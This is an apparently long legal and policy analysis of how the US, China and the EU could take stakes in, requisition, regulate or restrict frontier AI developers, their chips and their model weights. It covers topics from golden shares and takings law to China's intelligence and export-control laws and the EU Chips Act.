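The best-known golden share is in U.S. Steel. The government demanded it in 2025 as a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy the firm, and it lets the government veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or shifting production abroad. The government could demand this because section 721 of the Defense Production Act lets the president block foreign acquisitions on security grounds. Section 721 does not expire with the rest of the Act, but it gives the government no leverage over an American developer unless a foreign investor wants control or a sensitive minority stake. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government veto the release of a new model or the publication of its weights, which would affect AI much more directly than owning a tenth of the company's ordinary shares.

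### Using inventions and paying later

The US government can use a company's patented inventions without owning any of the company. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, *Patent and copyright cases*, a patent owner whose invention the government uses without a license can sue for compensation in the US Court of Federal Claims, but cannot get an order stopping the use. The section also protects contractors that act with the government's authorization or consent. The Pentagon could therefore tell one chip company to use another's patented method, and the patent owner would have to sue the government, not its competitor.

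Officials can use the section without declaring an emergency or negotiating first, and sometimes threatening to use it is enough. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, the health secretary threatened to buy generic copies of Bayer's antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer cut its price. A guide from the Engelberg Center at New York University proposes using the section for shortages like that of the Covid-19 drug remdesivir, which hospitals had to ration in the summer of 2020.

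For AI, § 1498 is most useful for chips. It covers patents, copyrights and "mask works" (the layouts of semiconductor circuits). But it does not apply to claims that arise abroad, and most factories that make the best chips are in Taiwan.

28 U.S.C. § 1498 lets the government use patented inventions without the owner's permission, but it does not give the government model weights. Patents are published, so the government can already read how an invention works and lacks only permission to use it. Developers keep weights secret, and § 1498 does not mention trade secrets or require anyone to hand over a file. If the Pentagon wanted to run Claude without Anthropic, the section would let it use Anthropic's patented methods, but it would still have no model. Copyright would not help either. It is doubtful that weights qualify, because a training process, not a human author, determines the numbers.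 Even if they do, the government could not use a right to copy a file it cannot get.

If the government already had a copy of a developer's weights, perhaps on a classified server, the developer could win only money by suing for copyright infringement. It could also claim compensation for the loss of its trade secret. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), about a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency use one company's pesticide data to assess a competitor's product. The U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Takings Clause, but that the trial judge was wrong to block the program, because Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million on its data, could claim compensation afterwards. If Congress ordered developers to surrender their weights, they probably could not block the order either, but could claim compensation.

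The Monsanto ruling suggests a way for Congress to obtain model weights without paying compensation. The Court found a possible taking only for data that Monsanto submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality. After 1978, Monsanto knew the government might use its data and chose to submit it anyway in exchange for permission to sell its pesticides. Congress could try to copy this arrangement by licensing powerful models only if developers deposit the weights with the government. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) makes that approach riskier, because the Court refused to treat the ordinary right to sell raisins as a benefit that could justify taking part of the crop. The government would have to argue that permission to sell a powerful model is a benefit, like permission to sell a pesticide, and not an ordinary right.

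Courts have barely begun to apply these rules to AI. xAI argued that a California law requiring developers to describe their training data took its trade secrets without payment. Lawfare reports that a federal judge refused a preliminary injunction in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that the required summaries threatened any secret, and that xAI appealed. An order to hand over model weights would clearly involve a trade secret.

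### The federal portfolio

The government got its Intel shares mostly for money it had already promised. It agreed to pay Intel about $8.9 billion, with $5.7 billion from a CHIPS Act grant and $3.2 billion from a program to make chips for the Pentagon. In return, Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, at an average of $20.47 each. More than a third of these went into escrow, to be released as the Pentagon program pays out. By July 2026 the stake was worth $42 billion.

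These shares give the government little formal control. Intel announced that the government would have no board seat and no special right to information. The Commerce Department must vote with Intel's board except in a few cases, such as a proposal that would damage the company's relationship with the government. According to Roytburg, the deal also eliminated provisions in an earlier $2.2 billion grant that let the government recover money and share in profits.

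The government's strongest control right over Intel is a warrant, an option to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each within five years. Commerce can use it only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. At the July 2026 share price of about $97, selling the foundry would have let the government buy $23 billion worth of shares for less than $5 billion, at the other shareholders' expense. The warrant therefore strongly discourages a sale but doesn't formally forbid it.

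The government's influence may also exceed its formal rights. Two weeks before the deal, when the government held no stake in Intel, Trump publicly demanded that the company's chief executive resign. He dropped the demand after the two met and negotiated the stake.

The number of government stakes rose from 34 to 40 in three weeks in October 2026, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the deals (Smitson, 2026, *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals*, published on October 2; DeHaven, 2026, *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40*). Smitson describes one of them, a new Pentagon stake in tungsten, as resembling a golden share. The count in Cato's *Government Ownership Dashboard* (2026) includes pending deals and warrants the government has not used, so the government does not necessarily own shares in all 40 companies. It leaves out investments under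 the Development Finance Corporation's own equity program.

In *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, Klaassen (2026) repeated the figure on November 19 and called the stakes "bids for control, without an exit strategy". Nobody has published a plan for selling the stakes, which supports the point about exit. The claim about control fits U.S. Steel better than Intel, where the government committed to supporting the board.

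Oversight is weak in either case. At least four agencies hold the stakes, with no common public record, and the rise in Intel's value appears in no budget document. When Congress authorized the purchase of bank shares in 2008, it also created a special inspector general who reported to Congress every quarter. The portfolio may outlast this administration. DeHaven quotes Daleep Singh, a former adviser to President Biden, as saying "we have to institutionalize industrial policy."

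### Proposed stakes in AI developers

On June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) describes a proposed "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares, and reports that Anthropic was not taking part. A gift avoids the question of compensation, but federal agencies generally need legal authority to accept gifts, and Congress would have to decide how the public received the money. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) found that no legal mechanism existed.

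In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that each leading AI company give 5% of its equity to US sovereign funds (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion, or about $125 per American, although Trump had predicted that such an arrangement would make the public "very rich". The stake would also give the government little control, because a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. As of early December, the government did not appear to have taken a stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

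Altman's offer may have been more about protection than sharing wealth. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) treats it as a payment to keep Trump from attacking the company. Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A government that owned $42.6 billion of OpenAI would lose money if its regulation lowered the company's value, and would be under pressure to rescue the company in a crisis.

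Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own a 50% stake in the big AI companies, partly because they built their models from what he calls the "collective knowledge of humanity". *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that seizing the shares would violate the Takings Clause. That is a strong objection to a seizure without payment, because the clause requires compensation even if the owner built the property with other people's ideas. Paying for half of OpenAI at its March valuation would cost $426 billion.

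Supporters might have a stronger legal case if they called the transfer of shares to the government a tax paid in shares, since courts rarely treat taxes as takings. But opponents could answer that taxing a few companies half their equity is still a seizure. They could also call it a tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

### What government operation and ownership delivered

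In December 1917 trains were so backed up on the way to the eastern ports that President Wilson took over the railroads, using a 1916 law that let him do so in wartime. The companies kept title, and Congress set a rent based on their average income over three earlier years. A new Railroad Administration sent freight by the most direct routes, pooled the companies' cars and ordered locomotives to standard designs. The congestion eased, but wages rose faster than the government was willing to raise fares and freight charges, and it had lost more than $1 billion by the time it returned the lines in March 1920.

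A similar takeover of AI developers could pool the computing power they now spend on separate training runs. Pooling suited the railroads better, though, because traffic managers already knew how to move freight and the problem was coordination. Nobody knows which research will produce the next good model, so merging the labs could eliminate useful experiments.

The federal takeover of the telephone network in 1918 shows how a company can benefit from formally losing control. Congress authorized the takeover in July, and the Post Office supervised the network for a year from August 1. AT&T's managers kept running its system under contract, and the government paid the company and raised rates. When South Dakota sued over the increases, the Supreme Court ruled that federal control overrode the state's power to set rates. AT&T got its network back with the higher rates in place. An AI developer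 that wants protection from state regulators could find a similar arrangement attractive.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made a civilian commission the owner of all fissionable material, such as enriched uranium and plutonium, and of nearly all the plants that could make it, with compensation for private owners. It banned patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for producing the material. It also made information about these subjects "restricted data" from the moment anyone produced it, even a private scientist who had never worked for the government. Anyone who passed it on intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

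The government got the weapons it wanted under its nuclear monopoly, as the US stockpile grew from about a dozen bombs in 1947 to roughly 300 in 1950. General Electric operated the Hanford plutonium plant for the government, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory. The technology did not stay exclusive to the US for long. Soviet spies had already obtained the main secrets, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Civilian nuclear power developed slowly until 1954, when Congress let private companies build reactors under license.

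The main difference with AI is that private investors paid for today's models, whereas the government had paid about $2 billion for the wartime bomb project and already owned almost everything that the 1946 Act reserved to it. AI would also be harder to control than uranium plants, which are large and hard to hide, because anyone can copy a file of weights and Chinese developers already publish strong models. Restricting information would be harder still. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after another publication printed similar material. AI research is far more widely known than bomb design was, and a ban on publishing it would face the same First Amendment objections as that order.

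### The argument over nationalizing AI

The journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for nationalization in a column for the news site Zeteo at the end of October 2026. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) insists that owners should get nothing. He sees the issue as one of sovereignty, because a few men control a technology that could kill many people, destroy office jobs and become part of the national security apparatus. He cites the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and notes that the public cannot see inside the companies to judge such claims. He also objects to a bill Anthropic supports. He writes that it would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

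Ackerman is right that outsiders cannot check what the companies tell them, and that people who believe their own forecasts should not expect the public to let them decide. But a license requirement or compulsory inspections could also give the public a way to check. His argument for ownership depends on the claim that the companies would evade or capture any regulator.

Ackerman's legal plan has bigger problems. He calls the Defense Production Act the "lever of victory", but the Act has had no requisition power since 1953, and that power required the government to pay for what it took. Taking the companies without payment would require a constitutional amendment or the Supreme Court to abandon long-settled law. Ackerman acknowledges that France paid heavily for the companies it nationalized in the 1980s, and he rejects that model.

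Nationalization also poses a political problem, because the law would serve whichever president was in office. The Pentagon is the government's main customer for powerful models, and its leader wrote in January 2026 that moving too slowly was a greater danger than imperfect alignment. Public ownership would not make those models safer unless the law also specified who could order their use and who could refuse. Ackerman could answer that private ownership has not kept AI out of the military either.

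Adam Thierer opposes government ownership of AI companies in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets. He argues that competition shows which ideas work, and that under government ownership officials would have to decide which firms to support, which technical approaches to develop and which uses to allow. He applies this argument to minority stakes as well as outright ownership, and prefers to share wealth and reduce risk through broad taxes and general regulations.

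His argument is strongest against full nationalization or a golden share over model releases. It is weaker against a passive stake like the one in Intel, since a shareholder that must vote with the board does not choose technical approaches. The greater danger of a passive stake is favoritism, because the government would own part of one competitor while regulating all of them. Altman's plan for every leading company to give up the same percentage would reduce that problem among those companies but leave smaller rivals worse off.

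Supporters of nationalization also dispute that more competition is good. If companies release dangerous models because they fear falling behind, a single public developer could wait. That helps only if foreign developers wait too, and the Soviet Union ended the US nuclear monopoly in four years. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends public stakes on different grounds, arguing that critics overlook their "civic dividends". Those benefits probably depend more on the rules for spending the returns than on the size of the stake.

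### Soft nationalization

Thierer uses "soft" nationalization to mean equity stakes and profit-sharing. Others, including Inside Telecom's *State, Pentagon Want to Seize Control of Frontier AI Labs*, use it to mean growing state direction without a change of owner. Under the second kind, the government could end up deciding who may use a model, when the public gets it and what the military may do with it, while shareholders still own the company and bear its losses.

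In 2026, US officials gained influence over the release, access and use of AI models through several arrangements. After the June export order, Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable models and computing power for testing. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the Pentagon made "any lawful use" a condition of its AI contracts. Each arrangement rested on a different power or on no formal order.

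This method is cheaper for the state than ownership because the state does not need to buy shares and rarely owes compensation, since the company has usually agreed. Agreement also makes lawsuits less likely, so judges seldom decide whether officials had the power to demand what they got. A nationalization law would at least require Congress to debate the terms in public and vote on the cost.

Calling a company nationalized can overstate the government's control over it. Lockheed Martin sells most of its output to governments and accepts detailed control over its designs and exports, yet few people would call it nationalized. A more useful test is whether the company can still refuse the government's demands. In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. It lost government contracts but kept its models, its other customers and the right to sue. In June it received an export order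 that carried criminal penalties and complied the same night.

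## China's intelligence, mobilization and security laws

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, lose the contract and sue. A Chinese developer has much less room to do this. China's emergency laws give the government clearer powers over AI companies than the one sentence in the National Intelligence Law of 2017 that Western officials often cite to explain the difference. That sentence is vaguer and less important than its reputation suggests. In ordinary times, the government relies on licensing, investment reviews and pressure on the people who run the companies.

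### The National Intelligence Law

The National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) was China's first public law about its intelligence agencies. It has 32 short articles, and legislators amended it slightly in 2018.

Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law obliges every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. It does not mention data, technology or models.

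Article 14 gives the agencies the matching power to call on organizations and citizens for necessary support, assistance and cooperation. The Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean "request" or "require", and translators have used both. An agency might use this article to approach a cloud company about a customer, or an AI lab for help analyzing intercepted messages.

Under Article 17, officers may take priority use of an organization's vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, or lawfully requisition them, and may install their own equipment there. They must return the property promptly, pay for its use and compensate the owner for losses. An agency could therefore take over rooms in a data center, but it is less clear whether it could take over the servers, because the article lists communications equipment but not computers. The article also does not list information such as model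 weights.

Article 16 probably fits model weights better. Officers with the right approval and papers may enter restricted places, question people, and examine or take relevant files, materials and articles. A weights file could qualify if they could connect it to an intelligence task.

Under Article 28, the police can warn anyone who obstructs intelligence work or detain them for up to 15 days, and serious cases can lead to prosecution. The law also forbids officers to exceed their powers or leak trade secrets, and it lets anyone report abuses. But it does not require a judge to approve a request, and it gives companies no procedure for contesting one before they comply.

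### The dispute over Article 7

The American Security Project's *U.S. Firms and China's Data Regime* (2025), a briefing note from a Washington think tank, makes the broadest claim, that every company in China, Chinese or foreign, has had to hand its technology, intellectual property and customer data to the Communist Party since 2017. The text of the National Intelligence Law does not support this. It requires companies to help with intelligence work but creates no standing duty to deliver technology, so an AI lab that has received no request does not have to send its weights to anyone.

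The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020), an order from the US telecommunications regulator, barred the use of certain federal subsidies for equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. The regulator found that Articles 7, 14 and 17 of China's National Intelligence Law are broad enough for the government to compel Huawei to assist with espionage. It also concluded that the law could cover Huawei's American subsidiary, because the law does not define "organization" or limit the duty to China's territory. For this second conclusion, the regulator relied partly on a 2019 analysis by the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, which read an English version literally and did not try to interpret the law as a Chinese court would.

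When the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) upheld the law against TikTok's Chinese ownership, it stated as fact that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, has a duty to assist Chinese intelligence. It did not analyze the Chinese statutes.

Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, argued that earlier security laws mainly asked citizens to help guard against foreign spies, while the National Intelligence Law could require them to help Chinese agencies gather intelligence. Tanner also pointed out that the law states no right to refuse.

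Jeremy Daum, a senior fellow at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, disputed this reading in a 2024 article, *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter*. He finds it far from clear that Article 7 was meant to make anyone gather or share information. The law punishes obstruction but not failure to help. Article 7's words "in accordance with law" may also bring in limits from other statutes, such as China's personal information law.

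Daum's best evidence is Article 11, under which agencies should collect intelligence on conduct that endangers national security and involves foreign groups, in order to stop, prevent or punish that conduct. This looks more like counterintelligence than a program to acquire technology. The FCC cited Article 11 as permission for intelligence work outside China, but that permission is in Article 10, which allows agencies to use the "necessary" means at home and abroad. Article 10 supports the broad reading more than Article 11 does, although it covers the agencies' own work and not what a company must do.

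Daum writes that nothing in his analysis would stop the government from spying, and that a company would still struggle to resist a direct request from the police or security services.

In 2018 Huawei commissioned a 37-page opinion from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, and gave it to the American regulator as reassurance. The firm read the law narrowly, concluding that the authorities could not compel Huawei to plant spyware or back doors in its equipment, and that the law did not apply to the company's subsidiaries and staff outside China. The Chinese government has taken a similar position. In 2019 the Financial Times quoted Zhang Yesui, a deputy foreign minister, accepting that organizations must assist intelligence work but saying that China asks its companies to obey local law abroad.

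The Czech research project Sinopsis was skeptical of Huawei's lawyers. Its *Lawfare by proxy* notes that Zhong Lun's founding partner is a Party official within the firm. It adds that the London firm Clifford Chance, which reviewed the opinion for Huawei, said its review was not a legal opinion on Chinese law.

Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, had a more basic objection to the opinion. In remarks that *Huawei* (2019) reproduces, he argued that the government can pressure a company in many ways besides prosecution, because China is "a Leninist state that does not recognize any limits to government power". The opinion did not address what provincial and local governments might demand. According to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*, Clarke regards Chinese courts as an arm of the state rather than a check on it. Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania, another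 specialist in Chinese law, largely supported Huawei's position.

Daum and Clarke approach the question differently, but both doubt that the wording of Article 7 settles much. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, a collection of expert papers, likewise concludes that the law codified existing practice but also added significant new principles. The FCC argued that Huawei would be a risk even under a milder interpretation of the law, because officials could pressure the company through subsidies, its labor union or threats.

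If they are right, repealing Article 7 would do little to protect a foreign customer of a Chinese AI company. The customer's exposure depends more on where the company keeps its data and weights, and whether the staff who can access them live in China. The same applies to foreign developers with offices in China. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned that China's security laws may compel Chinese citizens who work for American firms in China to assist its intelligence services.

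Chinese companies sometimes resist. The ride-hailing company Didi at first refused to give data to police investigating the murders of passengers, and Tencent and Alibaba declined to supply transaction data to a credit-reporting program under the central bank. These cases show that a request can lead to bargaining, but they involved police and financial officials. A refusal to an intelligence agency would be much less likely to become public, because Article 7 makes the request a secret. The lack of a known case of an agency using the law to take a model is therefore weak evidence either way.

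### Laws written for emergencies

Intelligence agencies can use China's National Intelligence Law to obtain information, but the government has better legal tools for obtaining computing power in a war or disaster.

The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 grants the most explicit power to take property. When China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is under threat, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress can decide on a national or local mobilization, and the president then issues the order. "Unity" would cover a conflict over Taiwan. Once the order is issued, if state reserves cannot meet the need in time, governments at county level and above can requisition "civilian resources". The law defines these as the facilities, equipment, sites and other materials that organizations or individuals use for production, services or daily life.

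A data center and its chips easily fit this definition. Suppose a lab in Shanghai rents 20,000 GPUs in a private data center in Inner Mongolia, and the army needs them. The army would submit its request to the local government, which would register the machines, give the owner a receipt and let the army use them. The government must later return the equipment and compensate the owner for direct economic losses. The lab would lose its training run and probably could not claim compensation, since it does not own the machines.

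Model weights fit the definition poorly because they are neither equipment nor a site, but an army that took over servers would also obtain any models stored on them. Unlike the US Defense Production Act, the mobilization law also covers labor. The state can require men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 to perform defense duties, with some exemptions. Those duties center on supporting military operations, relieving war damage and keeping order, so officials could plausibly assign engineers to keep a military computing service running, but the case for making them develop a better model is weaker.

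The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, has a much lower threshold. It covers natural disasters, major accidents, public health emergencies and public security incidents, and applies without a declaration of war or mobilization. The government handling the emergency can requisition equipment, facilities, sites and vehicles, but must return them and pay compensation. It can also tell companies that make emergency supplies to keep producing them. After a public security incident, it can control the supply of electricity, fuel and water in a specific area. If officials could describe a runaway AI system as a public security incident, this power would give them a clearer basis for cutting electricity to a data center than any American law does.

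Local governments can misuse this power. In February 2020, during the Covid-19 outbreak, the city of Dali requisitioned a shipment of masks on its way to Chongqing, another hard-hit city. Higher authorities made Dali return the masks and punished its officials. A county with a large data center could similarly reserve its machines for local needs, even if most of their users live in other provinces.

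The Cybersecurity Law, amended in 2025 and translated by CSET at Georgetown University, lets the State Council (China's cabinet) approve temporary restrictions on network communications in a specific area to deal with a major public security incident. Such restrictions could cut off a data center or take a chatbot offline for a whole city. The law also requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies. After riots in Xinjiang in 2009, seven years before the law passed, the authorities cut off most internet access in the region for about ten months.

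The National Security Law of 2015 is mostly a framework for the other laws in this section. It requires citizens and organizations to give security agencies the support they need. WireScreen, a company that analyzes Chinese business data, considers these duties open-ended, which it finds unsurprising in a policy framework. Two other provisions are more useful to the state. One sets up security reviews of foreign investment and key technologies. The other applies after China declares an emergency, a state of war or a mobilization, and lets the agencies managing the crisis restrict rights and impose extra duties as far as other laws allow.

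| Law | When officials can use it | What it could reach in AI |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law | Any intelligence task | Data center premises, company files, possibly weights |
| National Defense Mobilization Law | After a decision to mobilize | Chips, servers, data centers and some staff |
| Emergency Response Law | During a disaster, accident, epidemic or public security incident | Servers, data centers and their power supply |
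| Cybersecurity Law | During a major public security incident, with State Council approval | Network links and online AI products |
| National Security Law | At any time for reviews, and in a declared crisis for special measures | Foreign purchases of AI companies and technology |

China's Administrative Litigation Law lets an owner sue over a requisition or the amount of compensation, but it bars courts from hearing cases about acts of state in national defense. A company might therefore be able to contest a requisition of its servers for flood relief, but a challenge to a wartime requisition would probably fail at the outset. If Clarke is right about the courts, even a lawsuit over flood relief gives little protection when senior officials care about the result.

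### Everyday levers

The Chinese government seldom needs emergency powers to influence an AI company, partly because the state already owns much of the infrastructure. China Telecom and China Mobile, both state-owned, run large cloud businesses, so the state can obtain computing power from them as their owner.

Registration gives the government control over AI products. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services. It can inspect providers, require them to explain their training data, and suspend their services if they do not correct violations. The rules do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the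 public in China, so they are much less useful for controlling research or exports.

Party committees give officials a channel inside companies. Huawei told the American regulator that its own committee was not unusual, because every company operating in China, including foreign-owned ones, must have one. The regulator answered that a company headquartered in China would find Party pressure harder to resist than the Chinese branch of a foreign company would. A Party committee in a private company has no general legal veto over management, and its influence depends on what the Party can do to the company and its managers by other means.

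The state also buys small stakes with special rights. In 2021 a company partly owned by a fund under the internet regulator acquired 1% of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the maker of the chatbot Doubao, along with the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. State investors later took a similar stake in a subsidiary of Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. The US government got no board seat for almost 10% of Intel, so the size of a stake is a poor guide to the control it gives. A single director can be outvoted, but gives the regulator early knowledge of the company's plans.

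China can restrict foreign travel by people who know how to build AI models. Its exit and entry law lets the authorities stop a citizen from leaving if the departure might harm national security or interests. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Keeping these people in the country makes it harder for foreign companies to hire them, but it does not ensure that they work well.

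### Meta's purchase of Manus

Several of these levers were involved in the case of Manus, a general-purpose AI agent that can do tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, which had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched it in March 2025. That year the company raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark. It then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), the move helped it avoid US limits on investment in Chinese AI companies.

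On December 29, 2025, Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion. In January, China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with the country's rules on technology exports and overseas investment. In March, the Financial Times reported that officials had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China during the review. In late April, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the acquisition on national security grounds and told the parties to reverse it.

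Meta had maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026), but it obeyed the order to reverse it. By June 12, Meta had reportedly cut all operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*).

On August 11 Manus announced its return to independence. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reported that Manus also told some users it would delete anything they had created since the day of the purchase, and gave them until August 23 to back it up. Manus attributed the deletion to regulatory requirements "in specific parts of the world" but did not name them. The founders were back in control by September, though China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's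 $2 Billion Deal* (2026) reported that ownership remained unsettled and that Tencent might become the largest shareholder.

Beijing could still put pressure on Manus after the company moved its registration to Singapore, although it had no direct power over Manus or its American buyer, Meta. Manus had developed its technology in China, and its founders were Chinese citizens whom officials could keep there. China blocks Meta's apps, but Meta still earned about $18 billion from advertisers based there in 2024, more than a tenth of its revenue. It probably had more to lose from defying the order than the deal was worth.

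The government was also protecting software and staff rather than a model. When Manus launched, it ran largely on Anthropic's Claude and versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Manus contributed the software that made those models work together as an agent, and the team that wrote it. An order can return shares and close access to systems, but Meta's engineers would still know what they had learned in the months before the separation.

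*Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, called the reversal rare. The reversal may affect other founders more than it directly affects Meta, because investors now have to consider whether Beijing will allow a Chinese-founded company to be sold, wherever it is registered. That could push founders to leave China earlier, before they have built anything officials might want to keep, or to accept Chinese buyers.

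### The draft export controls of October 2026

The Manus order concerned one company, but in October 2026 the Chinese government proposed using its catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export to set general rules on which AI technology may leave the country. An exporter cannot send a prohibited technology abroad and needs a license for a restricted one.

In August 2020, three weeks after President Trump's first order against TikTok, the Commerce Ministry added personalized recommendation technology and AI interfaces to the catalogue's restricted list, as Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* explains. This gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok that included its algorithm. The December 2023 revision shortened the catalogue from 164 items to 134, with 34 deletions and 4 additions, according to Covington's *China Revises Catalogue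 of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023).

The new draft followed months of discussion. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) describes closed-door talks from June between officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

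On October 16, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control lists, 23 of them in AI. Of the 40, 14 would be prohibited from export and 26 restricted. The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the prohibited items would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and also agents that serve defense, core government work or critical information infrastructure. The draft also lists design technology for advanced AI chips with stacked parts.

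The proposed limits on commercial models are wider. According to China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026), they could cover models that have at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) or certain leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size. A threshold based on size alone would be easy to avoid, since a developer could stop at 1.9 trillion parameters and lose little performance. The capability test would prevent this, but it would also give officials more discretion and make it harder for companies to know which models are covered.

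A foreign customer's remaining access would depend on how the model was delivered, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

| How a foreign customer gets a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| The Chinese company deploys it on servers abroad | Needs an export license |
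| From weights or papers that are already public | Exempt |
| From a new open-source release | Simplified licensing |

A bank in Brazil could therefore go on sending questions to a Chinese model running in China. If the bank wanted the model on its own servers, to keep its customers' records at home, the Chinese developer would need a license. The US export order of June 2026 took the opposite approach and barred foreigners from using two models at all. China's draft would keep the technology in the country but let companies sell the service, so foreign users' data would pass through servers that Chinese officials can reach. It is unknown whether the ministries intended to give officials that access.

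Open-source releases are difficult for the ministries to regulate. Chinese developers have won many foreign users by publishing model weights, but nobody can recall weights once they are published, so the state's last chance to control them is to require a license before publication. Simplified licensing suggests that the ministries want this business to continue, though developers would still need permission.

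*China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that the ministries called the restrictions necessary and cited the danger of misuse and abuse. According to China Money Network, they also referred to keeping AI under human control and preventing attacks on critical infrastructure. The Commerce Ministry says that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. It called the revision routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). That description is hard to reconcile with months of private talks about the most advanced models. The misuse argument is more plausible for models with strong hacking abilities than for the chip designs on the same list, where the restriction looks like ordinary protection of an industrial advantage. Beijing had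 already used export limits in a dispute over a single company in 2025, when it blocked shipments from the chipmaker Nexperia's Chinese factory in response to a Dutch order.

The catalogue was still a draft on October 29, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. However, EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since October 16, the day the ministries published the draft. The catalogue's December 2022 draft took a year to become final, so developers could spend a long time registering exports without knowing which will later need a license.

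## European Union crisis powers over chips, digital services and models

In a chip crisis, European Union (EU) institutions can make some factories fill certain orders first. They can also require large online platforms to respond to a crisis, and have an AI model taken off the European market. They cannot take over a data center and its chips, as local officials in China can under emergency laws, or make a company supply computing time or hand over a model for official use. EU institutions can do only what the treaties and EU laws allow, and the 27 member states keep responsibility for national security.

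The European Commission and the Council share most of these powers. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes emergency measures and carries them out. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, decides whether a shortage counts as an emergency.

### How the EU declares a chip crisis

The EU passed the Chips Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/1781, after chip shortages during the Covid-19 pandemic left carmakers and other industries without parts. It has been in force since September 2023. Much of the Act concerns subsidies and research, but one chapter sets out how the EU should respond when chips run short.

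In the first stage, monitoring, the Commission maps which European industries depend on which chips and where the bottlenecks are. It then draws up early warning indicators, such as longer delivery times, unusual price rises and foreign export restrictions. Member states identify the companies whose failure would disrupt supply. Companies answer questions voluntarily at this stage.

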